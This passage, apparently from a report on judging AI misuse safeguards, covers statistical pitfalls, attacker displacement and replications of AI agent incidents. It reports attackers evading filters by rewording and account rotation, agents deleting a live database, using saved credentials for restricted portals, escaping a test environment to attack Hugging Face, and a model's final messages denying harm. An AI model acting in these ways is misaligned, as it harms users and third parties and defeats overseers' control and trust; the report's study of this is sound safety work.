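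This is fair evidence that the two events did not deter people on those sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. On one site, activity rose before the House vote, which suggests an existing trend, although users may have been anticipating the law. Better image generators would also increase deepfakes without affecting the other genres. The comparison also leaves out what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total across all sites could have fallen even as these three grew.

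### Safeguards tightened after a bad month

Companies tend to strengthen a safeguard just after harm has peaked. A more ordinary month usually follows an unusually bad one whether or not anyone acts, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose a company averages 20 independent incidents a month, and neither the threat nor the filter changes. By chance alone, a month with 30 or more will occur about once every four years. If the company tightens its filter after such a month and the change has no effect, it should still expect 20 incidents the next month. A drop to 20 would make the new setting seem to have prevented at least a third of the harm.

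When bad months partly persist, the expected figure for the next month is

mean + r × (bad month − mean)

where r is the correlation between one month and the next. With r = 0.5, a month of 30 leads to an expected 25. If the company then sees 18 incidents, it should credit the new filter with a 28% reduction (from 25) and not 40% (from 30).

A longer baseline removes most of the problem. Eleven ordinary months and one with 30 incidents average 20.8 incidents a month. The evaluator can also leave out the month that prompted the change, or look at what happened after equally bad months in the past when the company did nothing in response.

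The same effect can make a sound safeguard look broken. If a company relaxes its filter after an unusually quiet quarter, incidents will probably rise again even if relaxing the filter made no difference.

X imposed its restrictions when Grok was posting about 14 times as many images as before the surge. That number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, so comparing totals before and after would exaggerate the restrictions' effect. The share of images showing minimal attire is less prone to this error, because it was already about half before most of the surge.

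### Harms that should not move

The negative control that helped to compare Fable 5 with older models also works for comparisons over time. When a safeguard changes, a harm that it cannot affect should stay at the same level.

*Spotlight influenza*, a study of older people in Finland, checks flu vaccine estimates by looking at hospital stays for respiratory infections outside the flu season, which the vaccine cannot prevent. If vaccinated people have fewer of those as well, they were probably healthier to begin with. Researchers have made a similar check using infections in the first ten days after a COVID-19 vaccination, before the vaccine can have worked. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* concludes that any method finding an effect on an outcome the treatment cannot have affected is biased and has to be ruled out.

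Suppose breaches of a weapons filter fall from 50 to 25 after an update. Reports of spam, which the filter does not affect, also fall, from 1,000 to 600, perhaps because the company's reviewers were on holiday. Correcting for the fall in spam reports, as in the comparison of models, lowers the update's estimated effect from 50% to 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%.

The control must meet stricter conditions for this correction than for detecting a bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* treats the two as separate purposes, and even detection requires that the same hidden causes affect both outcomes. Spam would be a poor control if a news story about weapons had prompted people to test only the weapons filter.

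When incidents rise, comparing them with a control can narrow down the reason. If weapons breaches and spam reports both triple, the likely causes are more users, more attackers of every kind or better detection. If only weapons breaches triple, either the filter has weakened or that threat has grown, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

### Just under and just over the threshold

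A request that scores 0.801 is probably much like one that scores 0.799, but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocks only the first. Regression discontinuity compares what happens after requests just above the threshold with what happens after those just below it. It resembles an experiment with random thresholds, but the company does not have to change any settings or leave anyone less protected than usual.

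If the filter blocks everything above the threshold and nothing below it, the effect of a block is the jump in the outcome at that point. In practice other rules interfere, so some requests above the threshold get through and some below it do not. The "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this:

effect of a block = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share blocked

Suppose 30 of 1,000 conversations just under the threshold lead to harm, compared with 12 of 1,000 just over it. The system blocks 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The effect of blocking is (0.012 − 0.030) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.0225, so each 1,000 blocks prevent about 22 harms among conversations near the threshold.

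*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this design to 412 million English-language Facebook comments posted by adult US users between June and August 2022. Facebook scores comments for violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, and deletes those above a higher one and warns the user. For each user, the researchers took the first comment within five percentage points of a threshold and counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold.

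First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Having a comment deleted reduced that by 0.117 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151), or about half. After four weeks the reduction was 0.192. Users who had a comment deleted also wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but over four weeks the difference was small and not statistically significant. They seem to have gone back to commenting while breaking the rules less.

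Deletion also affected other people. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of deletion, later participants other than the original commenter had 0.88 fewer comments hidden or deleted. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads, and none from hiding comments in threads of any length.

The outcome in this study comes from Facebook's own moderation. A user who learned to word threats so the classifier missed them would look like one who had stopped making threats. Human reviewers could check a sample of later comments from both sides of the threshold to see which had happened.

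The results apply only near the threshold, because that is the only place where similar comments receive different treatment. Facebook deletes nearly everything far above it, so few comparable comments stay up, and someone who posts an explicit death threat may react differently from someone whose comment was borderline. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the study compares deletion with hiding. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think it may therefore underestimate the full effect of deletion. They also note that hiding might work better at a different threshold.

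Comparing conversations just below and just above the threshold assumes that people cannot control which side they land on, but an attacker can do so by rewriting a request until it gets through. The evaluator can check for this by counting the conversations on each side. If 1,600 score just below the threshold and only 700 just above, where the numbers normally change smoothly, people are probably adjusting their requests to score below it. If the assumption holds, traits recorded beforehand, such as account age, should not jump at the threshold either.

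An AI company whose incidents have tripled can use this method to check its filter only near the threshold. If the jump there has shrunk since last year, blocks have become less effective, perhaps because people now try again elsewhere. If it hasn't, the filter may still have failed, because a new jailbreak could make a dangerous request look harmless and score 0.1, far below the threshold.

### Bounds from before deployment

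Before a safeguard is switched on, there is no jump to measure and no later period to compare, but an evaluator can still work out which results are possible. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) do this for systems that alert a human decision-maker. They run the new system on old records and check whether each prediction would have been correct.

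When only old records are available, the bounds depend on three main assumptions. The first is that the system doesn't change the outcome when it raises no alert. The second is that a correct alert never makes the outcome worse and a wrong one never makes it better. The third is that outcomes have a known best and worst value, which the method uses wherever the other two assumptions set no limit.

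The same reasoning works for a filter. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 conversations from before it installed a filter, and 100 of them led to harm. The filter would have flagged 1,000 of the conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. Assume first that wrong blocks cause no harm of this kind. At best, the filter prevents the 80 harms it flags and leaves the other 20. At worst, every blocked user finds a way round it and all 100 harms remain. Its efficacy is therefore between 0% and 80%. Without that assumption, each of the 920 wrongly flagged conversations could in theory turn harmful, and the upper limit would be 1,020 harms.

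Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on real data about judges who saw risk scores before setting bail. The outcome runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when defendants appear in court and judges require bail less often.

| Alert rule | Bounds | Width | True value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score above 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.696 |
| Risk score above 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.695 |

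The first rule flags 28% of defendants and the second 80%. The more cases a system flags, the less we can learn about its effect from the old records, because people may behave differently in each flagged case. An earlier method gave widths of 0.281 and 0.802 for the same two rules.

Bounds on a filter's efficacy that come only from old records always include the possibility of no effect, since every correct alert might change nothing and every wrong one might be harmless. So they can show that a filter is not good enough, but not that it works. If a company needs 95% efficacy and the upper bound is 80%, it knows before launch that it needs more than the filter. If it launches anyway and a fifth of the old harm continues, the threat may not have grown, because the filter could prevent at most 80% of that harm.

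The assumptions are also hard to check at this stage. Zhang and colleagues propose tests that could disprove them, such as checking whether people did worse under a correct prediction than an incorrect one, but these tests require trial data on at least two systems. The method also requires knowing which alerts would have been correct. When the researchers hid that information for defendants whom judges had not released without bail, the width for the first rule grew from 0.140 to 0.204. An AI company whose old filter already blocked some conversations similarly has no record of what those users would have done.

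## How attackers respond to a safeguard, and what that does to the estimates

The identity I = A × s × (1 − E) × d has separate terms for attempts (A) and the safeguard's efficacy (E), but the two are not independent. When a filter blocks attackers, some give up, some try harder and some go elsewhere, so a stricter filter changes A as well as E. If the attackers who remain are harder to stop, E then changes again even though the filter hasn't.

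### How an unchanged filter can seem to weaken

Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attempts in a quarter. Casual users make 950 of them, and the filter stops 99.9% of these. Skilled attackers make the other 50, and the filter stops half. Most of the casual users then hear that the filter works and stop trying.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Casual attempts | 950 | 100 |
| Skilled attempts | 50 | 50 |
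| Breaches | 26 | 25 |
| Measured efficacy | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The filter is as good against each group as before, and there is slightly less harm. Measured against the original 1,000 attempts, the safeguard now prevents 97.5% of breaches, because deterrence has replaced most of the blocking. An evaluator who looked only at the totals might wrongly report that the threat had shrunk by 85% and that the filter had developed a serious weakness.

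Overall efficacy is an average of the efficacy against each group, weighted by that group's share of the attempts:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

The weights depend on who is attacking, so no single figure describes the filter. Measured efficacy can also rise even as more attacks succeed. A fad for jailbreaks that brought in 5,000 casual attempts would raise measured efficacy to 99.4%, but it would also raise the number of breaches to 30. If each skilled success does ten times as much harm as a casual one, the filter prevents only 83% of the harm in the first quarter and 58% in the second.

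One remedy is to apply each quarter's group figures to the same mix of attackers. With 950 casual and 50 skilled attempts, the standardised figure is 97.4% in both quarters. Reporting the groups separately is safer, though, because a fixed mix can hide a real problem. If the filter's efficacy against skilled attackers fell from 50% to 40%, the standardised figure would drop by only half a percentage point, while breaches would rise by almost a fifth.

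Deterrence can change which attackers keep trying, so an evaluator has to sort attackers by something other than whether they succeeded, such as the tools they use or their record before the filter changed. Repeating a matched red-team test avoids this problem because deterrence does not change who takes part in the test.

### Vaccines that only seem to wear off

Epidemiologists have studied a similar illusion. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna, 2023) simulated an epidemic among 100,000 people, 40% of them vaccinated. Even when the vaccine gave everyone the same permanent protection, its measured effectiveness fell over time if some people had a much higher risk of infection than others. This happens because unvaccinated high-risk people fall ill early, become immune and leave the comparison, while vaccinated high-risk people stay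 in it longer and make the vaccinated group look worse later on.

In an invented example, 1,000 people are vaccinated and 1,000 are not. Without the vaccine, half of each group would have a 60% monthly risk of infection and the other half would have a 2% risk. The vaccine halves both risks.

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated | Measured effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 310 infections among 1,000 | 155 among 1,000 | 50% |
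| Second month | 130 among the remaining 690 | 110 among the remaining 845 | 31% |

Nikas and colleagues derive how fast this happens. Let r̄ᵤ and r̄ᵥ be the average risks among unvaccinated and vaccinated people who have not yet fallen ill, and σᵤ² and σᵥ² the variances of those risks. The ratio r̄ᵥ ÷ r̄ᵤ then changes at the rate

(σᵤ² × r̄ᵥ − σᵥ² × r̄ᵤ) ÷ r̄ᵤ²

If the vaccine reduces everyone's risk by the same percentage, this is always positive, so the vaccine seems to wear off. If it protects some people much better than others, σᵥ² is larger and the ratio can fall instead. Vaccinated people who are poorly protected fall ill early, and those who remain are better protected, so the vaccine looks increasingly effective. In the simulations, this second effect cancelled from less than 10% to more than 100% of the first, with a median of 29%.

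In a long holdout, attackers without the filter may get what they want within weeks and stop, while blocked attackers keep trying. The filter's measured efficacy would then fall even if no one had found a new jailbreak. If the most skilled attackers in the protected group also succeed early and leave, measured efficacy could instead rise. The first weeks of a holdout are least affected, because few attackers have left by then.

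The distortion can be small. *Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* estimates that in Hong Kong's 2012–13 flu season, this kind of selection exaggerated the decline in the vaccine's effectiveness by 5.9 percentage points over 270 days, but by only 1.3 points over the first 120. It concludes that selection probably does not explain the decline. An AI company should be at least as cautious about blaming selection when its filter's efficacy falls, because attackers deliberately look for new ways past the filter.

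### Deterrence, displacement and escalation

Attackers can respond to a safeguard in several ways, each of which distorts the evidence differently. They may give up the attempt altogether (deterrence), move to another model, tool or method (displacement), or put in more effort or skill or choose a more harmful goal (escalation).

| Response | Red-team tests | Counts of attempts in traffic | Incidents before and after |
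|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Understate the benefit, because paid testers keep trying | Understate the threat that would exist without the safeguard | Include the benefit, but can make the filter look better at blocking than it is |
| Displacement | Overstate the fall in total harm | Make the threat look smaller when it has only moved | Overstate the fall in total harm |
| Escalation | Overstate efficacy if attackers now work harder than the testers did | Overstate the number of attackers if they retry, and understate it if they disguise their requests | Overstate the lasting benefit if attackers have not yet had time to adapt |

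Deterrence and displacement look the same in a company's own records because the attempts stop in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the company.

Attackers can cancel an improvement in a safeguard by making more attempts. Consider again the filter that stops 99% of requests but only about 37% of people who send 100 variations. Suppose the company improves it so that only 0.5% of requests get through. If people still send 100 variations, the filter stops about 61% of them, but if they send 200, it stops only about 37%, as before. The log would then show twice as many attempts and an efficacy of 99.5% per request. An evaluator who counted requests would see a better filter facing a larger threat, even though the same number of people were succeeding.

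### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what else had changed, using quarterly counts of several types of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. It estimated the effects of six policies with a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each type of attack from recent counts of all the types.

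Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but attackers carried out more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which they seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies later reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. An evaluator who counted only hijackings would have credited the detectors with the whole fall in hijackings and missed the increase in other attacks.

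CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of research on crime prevention, gives figures from a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security led to about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they provide little information about modern airports.

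This is good evidence that some attackers changed methods, but it does not prove that the detectors achieved nothing. The combined estimate is uncertain, and it counts each attack equally, even though a hijacking can endanger everyone on a plane. There is also evidence of deterrence. In *Testing a rational choice model* (2005), Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015), Hsu and Apel argue that displacement is far from inevitable and often depends on the details of the attack.

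Substitution can also raise the harm per attack. According to the US National Science Foundation's account of his research, Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and targeted people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but harmed more people. Attacks may also become deadlier for reasons other than defences. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that an incident after the Cold War was 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone than an earlier one, and links this to the growth of religious terrorism.

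### Police patrols in Bogotá

Policing trials offer stronger evidence, because researchers can randomise where officers go and count crime in the surrounding streets. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) ran a trial with the city of Bogotá on 1,919 street segments, most of them with moderate or high crime. For eight months, police increased patrols on 756 of these from 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city also assigned 201 segments to get better lighting and cleaning, and some segments received both the extra patrols and these improvements.

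To look for displacement, the researchers sorted the other streets by distance from the treated ones. They tested for extra crime nearby, using unaffected streets as the comparison group. They also tracked 77,848 street segments outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it.

The two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but the best estimate for the whole city was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%. The 90% interval includes zero, so the measures may not have raised crime. But the trial rules out a large benefit. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the published version, excludes a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

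The 800 extra crimes are the net result of 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that thieves with a lasting motive moved to another street, while people who might have committed a violent crime on impulse did not.

Most other trials suggest the opposite. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places. Of 40 tests for effects on nearby crime, 29 favoured a fall and 11 favoured displacement. Only one of those 11, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, was statistically significant.

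Each side has a reasonable criticism of the other's evidence. Braga and colleagues note that treated and untreated streets in Bogotá were so close together that the patrols probably affected both. Blattman and colleagues object that the typical trial in the wider literature has fewer than 30 places in each group, too few to detect small effects nearby. Braga and colleagues accept that displacement is very hard to detect, because most studies look only at the immediate surroundings and crime may move further away or change in type.

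In Bogotá, the estimated displacement works out at roughly one extra crime for every 90 nearby streets over eight months, too few to notice on any one street. Attackers leaving an AI model could similarly spread across many others without a visible rise in misuse on any of them. Organised fraud may resemble Bogotá's property crime, since the motive remains after a block and trying another model usually takes little effort. Someone who asks a chatbot for an abusive image on impulse may be easier to deter. These are only analogies, but they are a reason to estimate displacement separately for each type of misuse.

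### A surveillance system that outlived its builder's account

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates Anthropic's latest threat report to 10 September. One case in the report involves a person who was probably a consultant in Bamako, Mali, working with the state intelligence service. This person used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant.

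Anthropic banned the account, which prevented only whatever the consultant would have added to the system with Claude's help. The ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic's records therefore list the misuse as ending on the day of the ban, although the harm in Mali can continue for as long as the intelligence service uses the system.

The case is clear evidence that a ban can end the incident for the provider without ending the harm. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because the local models were part of the system and not a replacement for Claude. It would be displacement if the consultant has since continued the work with another coding model.

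A smaller case from Kenya comes closer. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts meant to look spontaneous. The tip suggests that the same people used both companies' models, either in turn or at the same time. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had influenced real people.

Other cases show attackers adapting without leaving Claude. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Counting accounts would make him look like 29 attackers, and banning one account would barely have slowed him. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages five or six requests per account per day, so a detector looking for unusually busy accounts would probably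 have missed them.

Rewording can distort a count of requests in the same way. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese police, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A log of the first request would show one successful block, but a count by person would record a failure because the user eventually got help.

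Selected cases like these cannot show what share of banned users move to open-weight models. To estimate that share, an evaluator would need to follow a whole group of banned users, for example by asking other companies to search for the same payment details, web addresses or code. Even that would miss people who run a model on their own computers, unless their later attacks left similar traces.

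### One provider's incidents and total harm

Suppose 100 attackers use a company's model, and all of them would succeed without a filter. The filter stops 80. Half of those give up, and the other 40 move to an open-weight model, where 60% of them succeed. The company's incidents fall from 100 to 20, an efficacy of 80%. But another 24 attackers succeed elsewhere, so total successes fall only to 44, an efficacy of 56%. In general,

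total efficacy = provider efficacy × (1 − m × q)

where m is the share of stopped attackers who move, and q is the average harm each of them then does, relative to what they would have done with the original model. Here m is 0.5 and q is 0.6. If m × q is greater than 1, the filter increases total harm. That could happen if most attackers moved to a tool that let them do more damage.

The case for judging a company by its own incidents is that it controls its own product and can measure what happens there. Under this standard, a company also can't use rivals' models to excuse a weak filter. When several companies strengthen their filters, attackers have fewer good alternatives, which lowers q for everyone. And whether a particular safeguard failed depends on how well it stopped the attempts it faced.

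The case for judging by total harm is that victims do not care which model an attacker used. Sandler's figures on terrorism show how misleading a local record can be. From 1998 to 2000, only one of 480 international attacks on American interests took place on US soil. Sandler sees this as a sign that the US had deflected attacks abroad without making its people and property safe. Another possible reason is that American targets overseas were closer to the attackers.

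Sandler also warns of "deterrence races", in which each country spends more to push attacks towards the others. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes such defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones aimed at the attackers. Filters are defensive, while sharing information about attackers, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, is closer to proactive because it helps other companies stop the same people. Sandler expects countries to do too little proactive work because each can benefit from what the others do, and AI companies have a similar incentive to leave that work to others.

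Total harm is the better measure of whether society is safer, but one company's effect on it can be too small to see. Suppose banks record 10,000 AI-assisted frauds a quarter, including the 100 in the example. The filter prevents 56 of them, but the total would typically vary by about 100 by chance. The fall in the company's own incidents from 100 to 20 would be easy to see. The practical approach is therefore to measure the provider's efficacy directly, estimate m and q from what happens to blocked attackers, and publish the total effect as a range. If m could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and q is 0.6, the filter's total efficacy is between 42% and 70%.

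## Investigating a single incident

A rare kind of incident may happen only once, which leaves no quarters or groups to compare. A weaker filter and a larger threat can explain a single breach equally well, so an investigator has to find out how that breach happened.

Investigating a single incident means asking whether the harm would still have occurred if one thing had been different. *Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers ask this kind of question after every failure, such as whether an outage would have happened if a guardrail had fired earlier. It also recommends stating the assumptions behind the answer, recording what else changed at the same time, and trying to refute the result, for example by checking whether a change that should have no effect appears to have one.

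### Five states of a safeguard

The investigator first has to establish whether the safeguard was running, whether the harmful action passed through it, and what it did and when.

| State | Example | What the company misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Absent by design | A company turns off its filters to measure a model's full hacking ability | How much harm the model would do without them |
| Switched off by error | A software flag leaves Anthropic's contractor platforms without classifiers | How much traffic the safeguard covered |
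| Present but outside its scope | A filter looks for malicious instructions, but an agent deletes a database by mistake | What kind of threat it would face |
| Present and defeated | A jailbreak gets past a running classifier | Possibly the safeguard's efficacy |
| Working but too slow | A monitor raises the alarm after the data has gone | How quickly the monitor and staff would stop the harm |

Only the last two can mean that a safeguard was ineffective against the attempts it received. If somebody switches a safeguard off by mistake, the whole system becomes less effective, but the remedy is to switch it back on, not to build a better one. When a safeguard was absent by design, or the attempt fell outside its scope, the company has usually underestimated the threat or expected a different one.

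A safeguard that has been breached once may still be as effective as the company believed. If it blocks 99% of attempts, at least one breach in several hundred is expected. The investigator can learn more by repeating the technique that got through. If it works nine times out of ten, the safeguard is much less effective against that technique than the 99% figure would suggest.

### Rebuilding incidents without the blamed cause

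Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, test the explanations in incident reports by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, treats each report as a causal claim: an agent with a certain task, in an environment that contains a hazard, took an action that caused harm. ROGUE-AI builds two offline copies of the environment, one with the hazard and a matched control that lacks only the hazard. The hazard's effect is

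P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

The work has five steps:

1. AI agents searched the web and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.
2. Other agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 reports and corrected 76. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.
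3. From the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, agents built 108 replications of 96 incidents.
4. A model from a different company reviewed each replication. A deliberately reckless script also had to cause the harm in the incident copy and fail to cause it in the control.
5. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each condition three times. Ordinary code checked files, payments and messages afterwards to decide whether harm had occurred.

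The last step matters because agents' reports of their own actions are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%), but the five current models reproduced it in only 57 of these. Another 23 reproduced it only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after changes such as giving the agent more time or restoring a product detail missing from the report.

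A blind check supported the overall harm rate better than the verdicts on single incidents. A different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but the verdicts matched for only six of the 11 incidents. Some of that disagreement could be chance, since each version had only about three incident runs per incident. Still, an investigator should have more than one team rebuild an important case.

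### Replit and Medicare

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. One explanation is the agent's propensity, which is part of the threat and means the share of occasions on which the agent would do something harmful if nothing stopped it. The explanation in the report that Wang and colleagues tested is instead the environment, in which the agent's development work and the live website shared a database.

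In the rebuilt version, an agent that runs the project's ordinary tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The five models deleted the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

This supports the report's explanation. The shared database made the deletion possible, but whether it happened depended on which model was used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the records in any of 60 further runs.

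In September 2026, the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had accessed government health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In the reconstruction of the incident, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, compared with none of the 30 control runs. Since this happened in almost every run, replacing one current model with another would probably not have helped.

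Across all the replications, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained only 2%. That favours changing the environment first. However, Wang and colleagues did not have the companies' logs and mostly did not know which model had caused the original harm. Their results show that the blamed cause can produce the harm with today's models, but not that it caused the original incident. A failed replication does not prove a report false either, because the true harm rate could still be about 20% when 15 runs produce no harm.

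### Warnings tested as a safeguard

The same method can test a safeguard that was missing at the time. Wang and colleagues left the hazard in place and added short notes to what the agent read. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which it had most often caused harm.

| What they added | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
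| The user's rule, stated again | 67% to 80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

The placebo note, which did not mention the hazard, made little difference, so the full warning did more than interrupt the agent. Compared with the placebo, the warning prevented at least 97% of the harm with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at least 25% with each of the other models.

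A real warning system would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues knew which hazard each replication contained and wrote the warning to match, but a deployed system would have to recognise the hazard first. It would also give some false warnings, so agents or users might learn to ignore its warnings.

Another replication tested a safeguard that was in place but was defeated. The user had approved a tool for the agent, and someone then changed the tool's description. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval depended only on the tool's name, and in none of 16 runs when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the description, checked at every use.

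Replaying only the original incident can make a fix look better than it is. With checks such as spending limits and lists of permitted actions in place, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs. Wang and colleagues then wrote variants in which the same harmful action took a slightly different form, and the models caused harm in 98 of 352 runs. The two shares are not strictly comparable because the variants covered only some of the incidents, but several checks clearly responded to the form of an action rather than its effect.

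### The probability that a cause was necessary

Suppose a cause was present and harm followed. The probability that the harm would not have happened without that cause is called the probability of necessity:

probability of necessity = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

The relative risk is the harm rate with the cause divided by the harm rate without it. If a cause doubles the risk, the probability that it produced a particular case of harm is 50%. Courts sometimes use this reasoning to decide whether a chemical probably caused a person's illness.

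The formula assumes that the two groups differ only in the suspected cause, which a matched control is meant to ensure. It also assumes that the cause never prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, the result is a lower limit. Finally, the real incident has to resemble the cases used to calculate the two rates.

GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs and 1 of 549 control runs. The relative risk is about 98, so the probability of necessity is 99% (95% interval roughly 93% to 99.9%). It is still 94% when calculated from the lowest incident rate among the five models, 18%, and the highest control rate, 1%.

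A single incident provides less data. None of the 30 Medicare control runs ended in harm, so the estimated probability is 100%, but that result is also consistent with a true control rate of up to 9.5%, which would lower the probability to about 90%. None of the 15 Replit control runs ended in harm either, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%. With harm in half of the incident runs, the probability could be as low as 64%.

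These figures are high partly because the study's design required even a reckless script to fail in the control, so almost any harm in the incident copy produces a very high relative risk. The calculation confirms that the hazard was necessary but does not show which safeguard would have helped.

An investigator can treat the absence of a safeguard as the suspected cause of an incident. The probability of necessity is then the safeguard's efficacy. For example, if a filter with 80% efficacy was off by mistake when an incident happened, there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented the incident. This holds only if the incident was typical of those used to measure the filter's efficacy.

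A factor can have a high probability of necessity whether the harm is rare or common. Suppose half of all agent sessions involving a shared live database end in a deletion. If one session in 10,000 involves such a database, there will be 50 deletions per million sessions. If one in 100 does, there will be 5,000, but the shared database is equally necessary in both cases.

Lists of incidents are too selective to supply the missing rate. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker, while 88 of the 89 that researchers demonstrated on commercial products had one. The share with attackers therefore depends heavily on which kind of report an investigator counts. To learn how often something similar has happened inside one company, the investigator needs to search that company's records, as Anthropic attempted with its 481 million transcripts.

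### Forty of 52 incidents rated preventable

Experiments take time, so many incident studies rely on people's judgement. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 publicly reported AI incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged whether controls around the model, such as permission checks, output filters and isolated test environments, could have stopped each one. They rated 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's internal goals.

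"Could have prevented" means that a suitable control is conceivable, so the 40 cases do not show that such controls are 77% effective. Effectiveness depends on how often a real control works. Ng and colleagues wrote the survey to support their argument that safety depends more on these controls than on training. They present it as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident.

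Ratings of this kind are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. A coder who knows that an agent deleted a database will naturally think of a rule against deleting databases. Beforehand, the company had to choose among hundreds of possible rules, many of which would have blocked useful work. An obvious remedy can also be ineffective. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, restating the user's rule, which might seem a sensible fix for the Replit case, still left harm in at least two-thirds of runs.

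Hiding the outcome from coders can reduce the bias. For example, coders could read logs from 40 agent runs, 20 of which ended in harm, with each log cut off just before a critical action, and say where they would have intervened. Stopping 16 of the harmful runs and 2 of the harmless ones would support their judgement, while stopping 16 of each would suggest only that they were cautious. Agreement between coders who know the outcome does not rule out the bias, because they can all share it.

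Some cases remain unresolved under either method. Press reports linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business to an AI agent called Kiro that tried to delete and recreate part of a system. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Ng and colleagues describe the case as disputed, and Wang and colleagues could not reproduce their cloud version of it. Reports like these usually describe the harmful command but not the conversation and tool results that led to it, so researchers rebuilding the incident have to guess them.

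### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

A company's own records can fill such gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research examine about 1,300 agent transcripts over six days.

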